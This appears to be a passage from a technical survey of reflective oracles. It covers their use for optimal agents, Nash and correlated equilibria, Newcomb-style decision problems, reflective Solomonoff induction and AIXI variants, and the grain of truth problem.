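Suppose the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, which makes the agent take action 0 and receive $20. If action 1 paid $19.99, E would output 1 with probability 0.49975, and the oracle would still have to answer 0 with certainty.

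Uncertainty about the world changes only the averages U₀ and U₁. Suppose the agent assigns 30% probability to a world in which the two payments are swapped. Then U₀ = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 and U₁ = 0.825, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.45 and the agent still takes action 0.

### Why the agent takes the better action

Theorem 3.1 states that the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2) if and only if A takes an action with the highest expected utility. To prove it, we average E's output probability over everything that can happen in the two runs:

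P(E = 1) = 1/2 + (U₁ − U₀)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when U₁ > U₀, and below 1/2 exactly when U₁ < U₀. The reflection conditions for (E, 1/2) therefore require the oracle to answer 1 when action 1 is better and 0 when action 0 is better. A outputs the oracle's answer, so it maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle meets these conditions. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and any choice is optimal.

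An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare the better one with action 2, and so on. With k actions, this takes k − 1 comparisons.

In the $20 example, E doesn't have to predict A, because W_A overrides A's output. Self-reference arises when something else in the world predicts the agent. Suppose the world contains a guesser that queries the oracle on (A, 1/2), and the agent wins a dollar if its action differs from the guess. E then runs a world that queries the oracle about A, and A queries the oracle about E. The agent and the guesser are in effect playing Matching Pennies, so each chooses either action with probability 1/2, and the agent wins half the time.

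Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice after the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals about the world. Against an accurate guesser, choosing 1 is evidence that the guess is 1, which makes 0 the better choice, and the reverse holds for choosing 0. So neither definite action is self-ratifying, but a fair coin flip is.

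### Several agents in one world

The same definition covers any number of agents. The world program is then W = F(A₁, …, Aₙ), where F maps the agents' actions to an outcome. Agent i's counterfactual world Wᵢ(a) replaces only agent i's action with a. Each agent has its own utility function and comparison machine Eᵢ, and its program is Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2). Each Eᵢ contains the other agents' programs, which refer to their own comparison machines. Quining allows these mutual references.

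In the corresponding game, player i's payoff is its expected utility from F when the players choose the actions a₁, …, aₙ. Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ outputs 1. According to Theorem 4.1, the strategies s₁, …, sₙ are a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2).

The proof applies Theorem 3.1 to each agent. When Eᵢ runs Wᵢ(a), every other agent in that world calls the oracle independently, so agent j takes action 1 with probability sⱼ. Agent i's expected utility in Wᵢ(a) is therefore its expected payoff from playing a against the others' mixed strategies. The oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) exactly when agent i makes a best response to those strategies, as a Nash equilibrium requires of every player.

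Conversely, every equilibrium of a finite two-action game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We let F list the actions, so that it makes no oracle calls beyond those of the agents. We then set the answer probability for (Eᵢ, 1/2) to sᵢ. These answers are correct because the strategies are an equilibrium. Theorem 2.1(ii) then gives correct answers to all other queries without changing these answers.

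jessicata (2015), in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, announced this link on 6 February, and her digest the following month calls it a one-to-one correspondence. That is true of the oracle's answers to the n queries. Many complete oracles lead to the same equilibrium, because they can differ in their answers about unrelated machines.

In this construction, an agent models other agents as parts of the program W, just as it models rocks or clouds. It needs no separate list of players, whereas classical game theory starts with one and treats the players differently from the rest of the world. Equilibrium play follows from each agent making the best choice in the world it models.

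### When a bounded oracle is enough

Neither theorem needs an oracle without a resource bound. Suppose F uses each agent's action once and makes no other oracle calls. The relevant queries are then (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2), and they have the three properties that guarantee an oracle:

- The set is finite, since it has n members.
- It is closed, because Eᵢ calls the oracle only by running the other agents, and each of those queries (Eⱼ, 1/2) for its own j.
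- It is bounded, because Eᵢ runs the world twice with n − 1 other agents in it, and so makes 2(n − 1) calls.

If F always finishes within T steps, Eᵢ takes a little more than 2T steps. All n agents are optimal under a bounded reflective oracle whose time bound covers both this running time and the length of the queries. F may also query the oracle about other machines, such as the guesser above, as long as we add those queries to the set and their machines also stay within the bound.

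The bound must cover the consequences of actions the agent never takes. If W_A(0) runs too long, so does E, and the oracle may then give any answer about E, even if action 0 would be disastrous. We could stop W_A after a fixed time and assign the unfinished outcome a utility of 0, but the agent would then avoid some actions only because their consequences take a long time to simulate.

An approximate oracle is nearly as good for this purpose. The steep-ramp oracle described earlier, with slope k, can err only when P(E = 1) is within 1/(2k) of 1/2. In that case, choosing the wrong action lowers the agent's expected utility by less than 1/k. If k = 1,000 and $20 has a utility of 1, the loss is under two cents.

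With a bounded oracle, the agent can consider a finite list of world programs with known running times, but it needs an unbounded oracle to learn which of all possible programs describes its world.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the agents in Theorem 4.1 have no way to choose between them. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing.

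Let action 1 be hunting stag, and divide the payoffs by 4 so that they are utilities between 0 and 1. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability s, then U₁ = s and U₀ = 3/4, so

P(E = 1) = 1/2 + (s − 3/4)/2.

Stag is the better choice only if s is above 3/4. There are three consistent solutions:

| Probability that the oracle answers 1 about each hunter | What happens | Average payoff per hunter |
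|---|---|---|
| 1 | both hunt stag | 4 |
| 3/4 | the hunters choose independently, and one is alone with the stag 3/8 of the time | 3 |
| 0 | both hunt hare | 3 |

The hunters' programs are identical in all three cases. If the oracle's answers lead to the third solution, each hunter correctly predicts that the other will choose hare, and so chooses hare as the best response. The predictions are accurate only because both hunters act on them, and neither hunter can do better by changing only their own choice.

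Researchers have tried to rule out bad solutions by adding conditions on the oracle. One idea in the *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a workshop on 9 May 2015, is to add a little noise to every oracle call and keep only the solutions that persist as the noise shrinks to zero. This corresponds to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory. It helps in a game where both players win only if both choose 1. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, but the slightest chance that the other will choose 1 makes 1 the better choice. The method doesn't help in the stag hunt, where hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time.

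Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposes selecting the oracle by its results. Every machine gets a utility function, and we choose a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some machines better off without making others worse off. In the stag hunt, this would select the first solution. If the condition covered all machines, it would exclude no oracle, because every machine has a counterpart with opposite preferences, so any change makes some machine worse off. Garrabrant therefore counts only the machines that a computation depends on, directly or through other queries, so an onlooker who wants the hunters to fail has no influence on the choice.

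This proposal remains incomplete. It defines dependence by which machines a program queries, a definition Garrabrant calls clunky. He later stopped the series because a coauthor planned to write a formal paper. Years later, when a reader could not find that paper, he pointed to Diffractor's work. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game with any number of players and moves.

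Choosing a better oracle helps only if a better solution exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Causal agents therefore defect under every reflective oracle.

*Reflective oracles and superationality*, written after an exchange with Jessica Taylor, changes the agents instead. Its agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' strategies. If a small joint change would benefit both players, the agent makes its own part of that change with a small probability. Its strategy is stable only if no such change exists, so two of these agents cannot settle on mutual defection. Against a player that always defects, however, the agent ends up cooperating, because it keeps making its part of the joint change while the other player never does the same. A modified version defects whenever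 its expected payoff would fall below the level it can guarantee by itself. Raising that minimum gets more from some opponents, but two agents that both set it too high defect against each other.

In the stag hunt, these agents can still get stuck choosing hare. If both hunters raise their probability of choosing stag from 0 to q, each hunter's average payoff becomes 4q² + 3(1 − q), which falls until q reaches 3/8 and does not return to 3 until q = 3/4. A small increase therefore lowers the payoff, so the agent would have to accept a loss before it could gain. If it raised its own probability to 3/4 and the other hunter always chose hare, its payoff would drop from 3 to 0.75.

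A related problem is that the oracle's answers to different agents are independent. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés and have no preference between them. If the oracle randomises equally for each friend, they miss each other half the time. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes an oracle that draws all its answers from one joint distribution, so it can send both friends to the first café half the time and to the second the other half. Each answer only has to be correct given that the oracle gave it. The resulting strategies are correlated equilibria, which programs can find approximately in polynomial time. The post conjectures that programs can also find these oracles approximately in polynomial time when the set of queries is finite.

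To allow correlated answers without the liar paradox, the post forbids machines whose query depends on the oracle's answer to that same machine. Correlated answers do not rule out bad equilibria, since hunting hare together is still a consistent solution.

### Counterfactuals written by hand

Theorem 3.1 takes the counterfactual world W_A as given. The only requirement linking it to the real world is W = W_A(A), which restricts W_A only for actions the agent actually takes.

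An agent with a coherent model can still make a bad decision. Suppose that, in the $20 example, the designer mistakenly writes a W_A in which action 0 pays nothing. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.875, so the agent takes action 1 and receives $15, which is $5 less than it would have received from action 0. W_A(1) predicts exactly this outcome, so the requirement still holds, and the agent's predictions about itself are also correct. The agent never observes anything that contradicts the mistake, because it never takes action 0.

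An apparent alternative is to treat the agent's action as evidence and calculate the expected utility given that action. The Stanford workshop defined an "evidential equilibrium" in this way and found that it permits mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players almost always both cooperate and otherwise both defect, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other cooperates.

However, the definition has the same weakness at actions that the players almost never take. Players can hold any belief about what would accompany such an action, so a sufficiently pessimistic belief can justify nearly any choice. A commenter on the *MIRIx Stanford report* pointed out that an action qualifies if every alternative could, in some case, turn out no better. The report's author agreed that the definition was probably wrong and offered another, but then added that the new one also seemed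 wrong.

### Decisions that others copy or predict

When the world contains a copy or a prediction of the agent, even a correct causal counterfactual gives a result that many decision theorists reject. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (action 0) or both boxes (action 1).

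The predictor can make the same query as the agent, (E, 1/2), in a separate call. W_A(a) replaces the agent's action but not the prediction, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. If we scale the largest possible total, $1,001,000, to a utility of 1, E outputs 1 with probability of about 0.5005. This exceeds 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 to both the predictor and the agent, and the agent gets $1,000. Defenders of causal decision theory accept this result because the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box. Critics reply that agents who take one box get $1 million.

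Updateless decision theory aims to avoid this outcome by asking what would happen if every computation of the agent's decision had a given result. Jessica Taylor tried to express this with oracles in early 2015. Her comparison machine runs the whole world under two modified oracles, which match the real one except that one always answers the query (E, 1/2) with 1 and the other always answers it with 0. Both the action and the prediction change, so the comparison is between $1,000 and $1 million. E outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.001, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The same method makes the agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

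The agent takes both boxes if the predictor queries the oracle on (A, 1/2) instead of (E, 1/2), where A only outputs the oracle's answer about E. The prediction should still follow the agent's decision, but the modified oracles change only the answer about E and keep the original answer about A, so the agent's comparison holds the prediction fixed. Similarly, the agent defects against a program that always makes the same decision as it does but has slightly different code. In her March 2015 digest, jessicata calls the formalism "unsatisfactory" because the agent acts as if its decision determined only the actions of exact copies.

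The modified oracle fails because it is no longer reflective, and in general we cannot make it so. If E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, an oracle that answers 0 to the query (E, 1/2) is wrong by definition. Theorem 2.1(ii) partly solves this problem by letting us fix the answer to that query and still have an oracle that answers every other query correctly. With the answer fixed at 0, A always outputs 0, so the oracle must answer 0 about A and the predictor is right again. But there may be several such oracles, and E can query only the one it runs with. Fixing the answer also does not link the agent to a program that makes the same decision using its own comparison machine.

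In another approach, the agent responds to what other programs do, regardless of how they are written. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier equilibria in such games were brittle, but programs that run their opponents are more robust.

With a reflective oracle, a player can imitate its opponent without running it. Suppose it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, using the sampling method described earlier. If two such players cooperate with probabilities x and y, then

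x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x.

The only solution is x = y = 1, so the two imitators always cooperate, even if their code differs. Against a player that always defects, the imitator cooperates only with probability ε. Under a time bound, the probability that two imitators cooperate falls short of 1, but only slightly if the sampling error is much smaller than ε. If ε were zero, the equations would reduce to x = y, and any shared probability of cooperation would be a solution. Garrabrant uses this case to show why the choice of oracle matters.

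The imitator is a rule for one game rather than a decision theory. It does not calculate expected utilities, and it cooperates with a player that would cooperate regardless, although defecting would give it higher utility. A general updateless theory is still under development. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study several versions in *Understanding Trust* (2025), while Wyeth, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), finds the current versions unsatisfactory. His own agent treats its actions as evidence and uses a reflective oracle to predict them. For games against copies, he suggests combining it with a specially chosen cooperative oracle, but he has not yet studied this.

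## Learning agents whose hypotheses include themselves

The agents in the previous section know which program runs their world, or choose among a few candidates. A learning agent has to start with every program that might run its world and narrow the list by observation. If the world contains other learning agents, or the agent itself, the list has to include programs that use the agent's own way of reasoning. Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the standard ideals of learning and acting, do not meet this requirement, but researchers have used the unbounded reflective oracle to define versions that do.

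### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Each hypothesis ν gives every finite string x a probability ν(x) and has a weight w(ν), which is larger for shorter programs. The predictor is the weighted mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

After observing x, the mixture ξ forecasts a 1 with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x). No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for every ν on the list. We then say that ξ dominates ν. If ν has weight 1/1,000, the data can be at most 1,000 times as probable under ν as under the mixture, however long the sequence is. The mixture's forecasts therefore cannot stay clearly worse than ν's, because the ratio of the two probabilities would eventually exceed this limit.

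The natural hypotheses are the programs that always produce a next bit, but Kusum explains that no program can list exactly the hypotheses these programs define. Solomonoff induction therefore also includes programs that sometimes run forever, so their probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than 1. A program can approximate the mixture over this larger class from below, but the forecasts are ratios of such numbers, so in general they are only limit-computable. A world whose events depend on the predictor's forecasts can therefore be missing from the predictor's hypotheses.

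AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that produce percepts in response to actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Finding that action requires a search over future plans as well as the mixture's forecasts, so AIXI is not among its own hypotheses either. If two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment that its hypotheses do not cover. Wyeth likens AIXI to the player of a video game, who exchanges signals with the game from outside it.

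### Completing a machine that may never halt

Suppose that a machine T, given the history x, outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and runs forever with probability 1/4. A proper hypothesis must divide that last 1/4 between the outputs 1 and 0. Under the stricter definition of a reflective oracle, the oracle's answers about T must fit a single probability q, which here can be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4. The completed hypothesis gives 1 the probability q and 0 the probability 1 − q.

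A program can find q by the usual binary search, which cannot run forever because it never runs T. The search also doesn't reveal whether T halts, because a result of 0.6 could be the true output probability of a machine that always halts or the completed probability of one that doesn't.

Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise at every threshold between 1/2 and 3/4, so two searches may end at different points. They define the completed probability as the average end point. Under the stricter definition, every search converges to the same number.

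Completion gives every machine a proper hypothesis, so a list of all machines is also a list of all hypotheses. It doesn't change machines that always halt, so the class contains every computable hypothesis. But completion needs an oracle with no time limit, because T's answers must be consistent with outputs that appear only after an arbitrarily long run.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

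If the weights are computable and add up to 1, a program with the oracle can sample directly from the mixture's forecasts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* credits this step to the 2015 paper by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, which uses rejection sampling. The program draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and uses it to generate a string one bit longer than the history. If the string begins with the history, the program outputs the last bit. Otherwise it starts again. A hypothesis ν reproduces the history x with probability ν(x), so the output bit follows the mixture's forecast. Fair coin flips are among the hypotheses and give every history a positive probability, so the program halts with probability 1. This program is itself an oracle machine, so the mixture is one of its own hypotheses.

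Solomonoff's usual weights are 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest description. These weights add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* handles them with a machine Q that refers to its own completion. Let ζ(x) be the probability that the completed Q gives to x. After the history x, Q outputs the bit a with probability

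Σ w(ν) · ν(xa) / ζ(x)

and otherwise runs forever. Q finds ζ(x) by querying the oracle about itself on shorter histories, so it never runs a copy of itself. Completion can raise an output probability but never lower it. Therefore ζ(xa) is at least ζ(x) times the expression above, which is Σ w(ν) · ν(xa). The completed Q dominates every hypothesis in the class, including itself.

For example, suppose the only hypotheses are "every bit is 1" with weight 1/2 and "fair coin flips" with weight 1/4. For the first bit, Q outputs 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. Suppose the oracle completes the probability of a 1 to 3/4. The weighted sum for the string 11 is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, so after a first 1, Q outputs a second 1 with probability (9/16)/(3/4) = 3/4. Completion can only increase this probability, so ζ(11) is at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, as dominance requires.

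The class also contains an optimal policy for acting on these forecasts. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, rewards after the first ten steps carry less than 1/1,000 of the total weight. A machine can therefore estimate the value of each action to any desired precision by looking far enough ahead. It cannot detect exact ties, so it leaves the choice to the oracle, as the agents in the previous section do. Leike and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal, which the 2015 paper had stated without proof. There is always a deterministic optimal policy too, but typically no machine can compute it, even with the oracle.

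If several such agents know the game and one another's programs, their strategies again form a Nash equilibrium, this time of an infinitely long game. Each strategy would remain optimal even after moves that the players never make in equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

Agents that do not know each other's strategies have to learn them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

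This condition is hard to meet because the players choose best responses to their beliefs. The set of strategies they consider possible must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs over that set. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set with this property.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any beliefs about their members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The set of all strategies cannot serve as the hypothesis class either, because it is uncountable and no prior can give each member a positive probability.

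The set of strategies that machines can compute with a fixed reflective oracle solves the problem, because it includes every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates every strategy in the set, and best responses to that mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves a convergence result for computable repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. If every player uses the mixture as its belief about each opponent and plays a best response, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play from some time on closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The 2016 paper had claimed a similar result without constructing the set of strategies. It also required the players to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

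In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care about little beyond the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only if the two choices are worth exactly the same.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such set could exist. John Nachbar proved that several reasonable conditions on a set of strategies cannot all hold together. One of them, purity, requires that for every random strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves always have more than some minimum probability under the random one. The oracle's strategies violate purity. For example, one random strategy queries the oracle in round t about the t-th machine's next move and does the opposite. If the t-th machine's strategy is deterministic, it makes a different move in round t, so it cannot follow the random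 one throughout.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young altered each payoff by a tiny random amount. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players in Matching Pennies stop randomising. If they could also predict each other, the loser would switch. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* replies that its players have computable payoffs, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can complete the non-halting machines in the mixture so that the two choices have exactly equal expected payoffs. The first reply limits the theorem's scope, since a randomly drawn real number is almost never computable. The second makes the result depend heavily on the oracle, whose choices help determine what the players believe.

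### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players in Matching Pennies who do not know what game they are playing. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and is almost certain that any deviation means zero reward forever. The second always plays heads and holds a similar belief. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, which both prefer to zero reward. Neither ever tests its belief, although each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Both players assign the true situation a positive probability, but they never collect the evidence that would raise it.

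Thompson sampling avoids this by making the agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. Each period must be long enough that the rewards after it count for only a small fraction of the total. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's and the fraction is 1/8, the period is three steps.

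If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the environments that machines can compute with the oracle, they learn to play well in any computable game. For every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. The agents do not need to know at the start that other agents exist. However, they learn little about situations that never arise, and may respond badly in them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* also requires that the weights on the environments add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can estimate them, because otherwise the random draw could fail and leave the agent without a hypothesis.

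Both convergence theorems need the unbounded oracle, because they concern infinite play and an infinite list of hypotheses. If we choose a limit-computable oracle, the Thompson-sampling strategies are limit-computable too.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them. The alternative Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy and chooses its next action assuming it will act afterwards as the mixture predicts. The argument for its convergence required the agent's actual policy to be among these hypotheses, but the proposal gave no set of hypotheses for which this was true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are such a set.

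Wyeth removes the division between agent and environment from the hypotheses. His agent applies reflective Solomonoff induction to a single sequence of actions and percepts, then takes the action that it predicts will be followed by the most reward. With ordinary Solomonoff induction, no hypothesis on the list could compute the agent's actions, so the agent would not be guaranteed to learn to predict them. The unbounded oracle restores this guarantee. It also makes the single mixture nearly equivalent to Self-AIXI's two separate ones, since the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor.

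This helps an agent that does not fully control its own behaviour. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in one room flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to the room, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent predicts its later actions from experience, so it can learn that entering the room makes it misbehave.

The disadvantage is that an agent may distrust itself without reason. In an example that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, an agent wants to cross to another island and swims very well. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink. If it assigns too high a probability to making that choice, it never jumps in, and so never learns that it would have swum.

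Wyeth therefore also assumes that the agent trusts itself, meaning that it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own policy. His theorem is that if the environment is deterministic, then for every ε > 0, a small enough δ brings the agent's expected reward within ε of the best possible. He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken", because the proof does not account for the possibility that the agent undervalues actions it never takes. For example, if the swimmer's policy is to stay on the island, jumping has probability zero under the trusted hypothesis. The swimmer's beliefs about what would follow a jump then come entirely from the hypotheses that share the remaining weight, which may predict that it sinks. Wyeth thinks that a specially chosen oracle might repair the result, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

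*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies joint prediction of actions and percepts to games. Its agents take their own choices as evidence about similar agents, so an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper proves that under a prior that favors short programs, an agent's policy and its environment are always informative about each other. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight.

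Meulemans and colleagues also define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The theorem does not guarantee the stronger version, in which the beliefs match the true similarities between the agents. It assumes a grain of truth and holds however the agents obtain one. For agents whose hypotheses include all computable universes, Meulemans and colleagues use the unbounded reflective oracle to provide it.

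### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

The guarantees so far assume that some hypothesis describes everything the agent observes. Kusum considers rules that describe only part of it. For example, every even bit in a sequence might copy the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn this simple rule. In their sequence, the odd bits depend on the mixture's own forecasts, and the mixture infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

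A reflective predictor cannot fail in this way. One hypothesis uses the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits and predicts a copy for each even bit. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the class and the predictor dominates it. The two agree on the odd bits, so they can differ only on the even ones. If the hypothesis has weight 2⁻⁵⁰, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits is never less than 2⁻⁵⁰. The predictor can therefore give a correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times in the infinite sequence.

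Kusum's Theorem 2.6 extends this to rules that give only a range for the probability of the next bit, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8 after two 1s". The limits of the range must be computable, but the process that generates the data can be anything that respects them. Let dₜ be the distance between the predictor's forecast on step t and the permitted range. The theorem bounds the expected total of the squared distances:

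E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2.

Here K is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant. If K + C is 50 bits, the total is at most about 17.3, so the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 1,730. The distance converges to zero with probability 1.

The same kind of comparison proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it forecasts a 1 with probability near 70% infinitely often, about 70% of those bits are 1s in the long run. The exact statement uses a range of probabilities and gives less weight to forecasts near its edges. Logical inductors have a similar property, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove full convergence only when feedback arrives in time. This predictor always sees each bit before it forecasts the next.

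Any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is in the reflective class. Kusum's Theorem 3.2 gives a converse for a specially built predictor, whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. This predictor stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. If a hypothesis assigns probability p to a 1 after some history, the predictor's forecast after one of these strings is 1/3 + p/3. For p = 0.6, the forecast is about 0.533, and multiplying by three and subtracting 1 recovers p.

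No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the change affects at most one forecast along any sequence. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of its original probability and still dominates the class. The encoding is artificial, and reading it can require forecasts after histories that never occur. It is an open question whether the original predictor's forecasts also determine the whole class. All of Kusum's theorems use the unbounded oracle.

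### The choice of oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and none is canonical. Each gives its own class of hypotheses, predictor and version of AIXI, so there is no unique reflective AIXI.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction also involves an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes each hypothesis's weight by at most a constant factor. Changing the oracle can have a much larger effect. For any given oracle's predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, so it never predicts the sequence better than chance. But any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so a different reflective oracle makes this sequence computable, and that oracle's predictor becomes almost certain of each bit.

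The theorems hold for every reflective oracle. Each oracle's hypothesis class contains all the computable hypotheses, so each predictor learns any computable pattern. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* leaves open whether the classes have anything else in common. A single agent can also use its own oracle to model a world that contains no oracle, since the convergence results require only that the true environment be in the class.

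This reply does not cover several agents that reason about each other, because they must all use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls this assumption critical and says it is hard to justify for people. It suggests, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for people who share a culture or the parts of a single mind. Another possible reply is to choose the oracle by a further principle, as proposals for cooperative oracles do, but those proposals are incomplete.

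Kusum proves a limited form of uniqueness. If two predictors each dominate the same class and each has forecasts that determine the whole class, then any hypothesis's description lengths relative to the two predictors differ by at most a constant. This removes the dependence on how we encode the hypotheses, but the class still depends on the oracle.

### A bounded AIXI

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* and *Bounded Oracle Induction* both suggest using the bounded oracle for a resource-bounded AIXI, but neither builds one. Much of a simple version could come from constructions already described. Suppose the agent acts for N steps and considers all programs of at most L bits. A clock makes each program output a default percept if it runs too long, so no completion is needed.

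The agent could forecast the next bit of a percept by using the oracle to measure how often a randomly drawn program reproduces the history with that bit added, and dividing by how often one reproduces the history alone. The oracle inductor samples its worlds in a similar way. The machine in the agent's queries need not run the programs it draws, because it can sample their outputs through the oracle. The forecasting program could then run within the same time limit as its hypotheses, and so be one of them. For planning, a comparison machine could simulate the remaining steps once for each action, with the oracle supplying the agent's later choices.

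All these queries would form a finite closed set, so a suitable oracle would exist. We would still have to show that the forecast errors stay small enough for good decisions. The guarantees would also be weaker. With N and L fixed, the agent could not converge in the limit, and a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description might have too little weight to influence the agent's actions within N steps. Raising the limits over time, as the oracle inductor does, could make it meaningful to ask about convergence again, but the agent would also have to explore enough to learn.

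Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address agents with limited computing power, although he thinks studying approximations of AIXI may help. A bounded agent has to decide what to think about and when to use a calculator or a notepad, whereas AIXI would never need to do either. His doubt partly applies to an agent with a bounded oracle too, because such an agent can get the result of an exponentially long computation in the time it takes to write a query, so it would rarely have to choose which calculations are worth doing.
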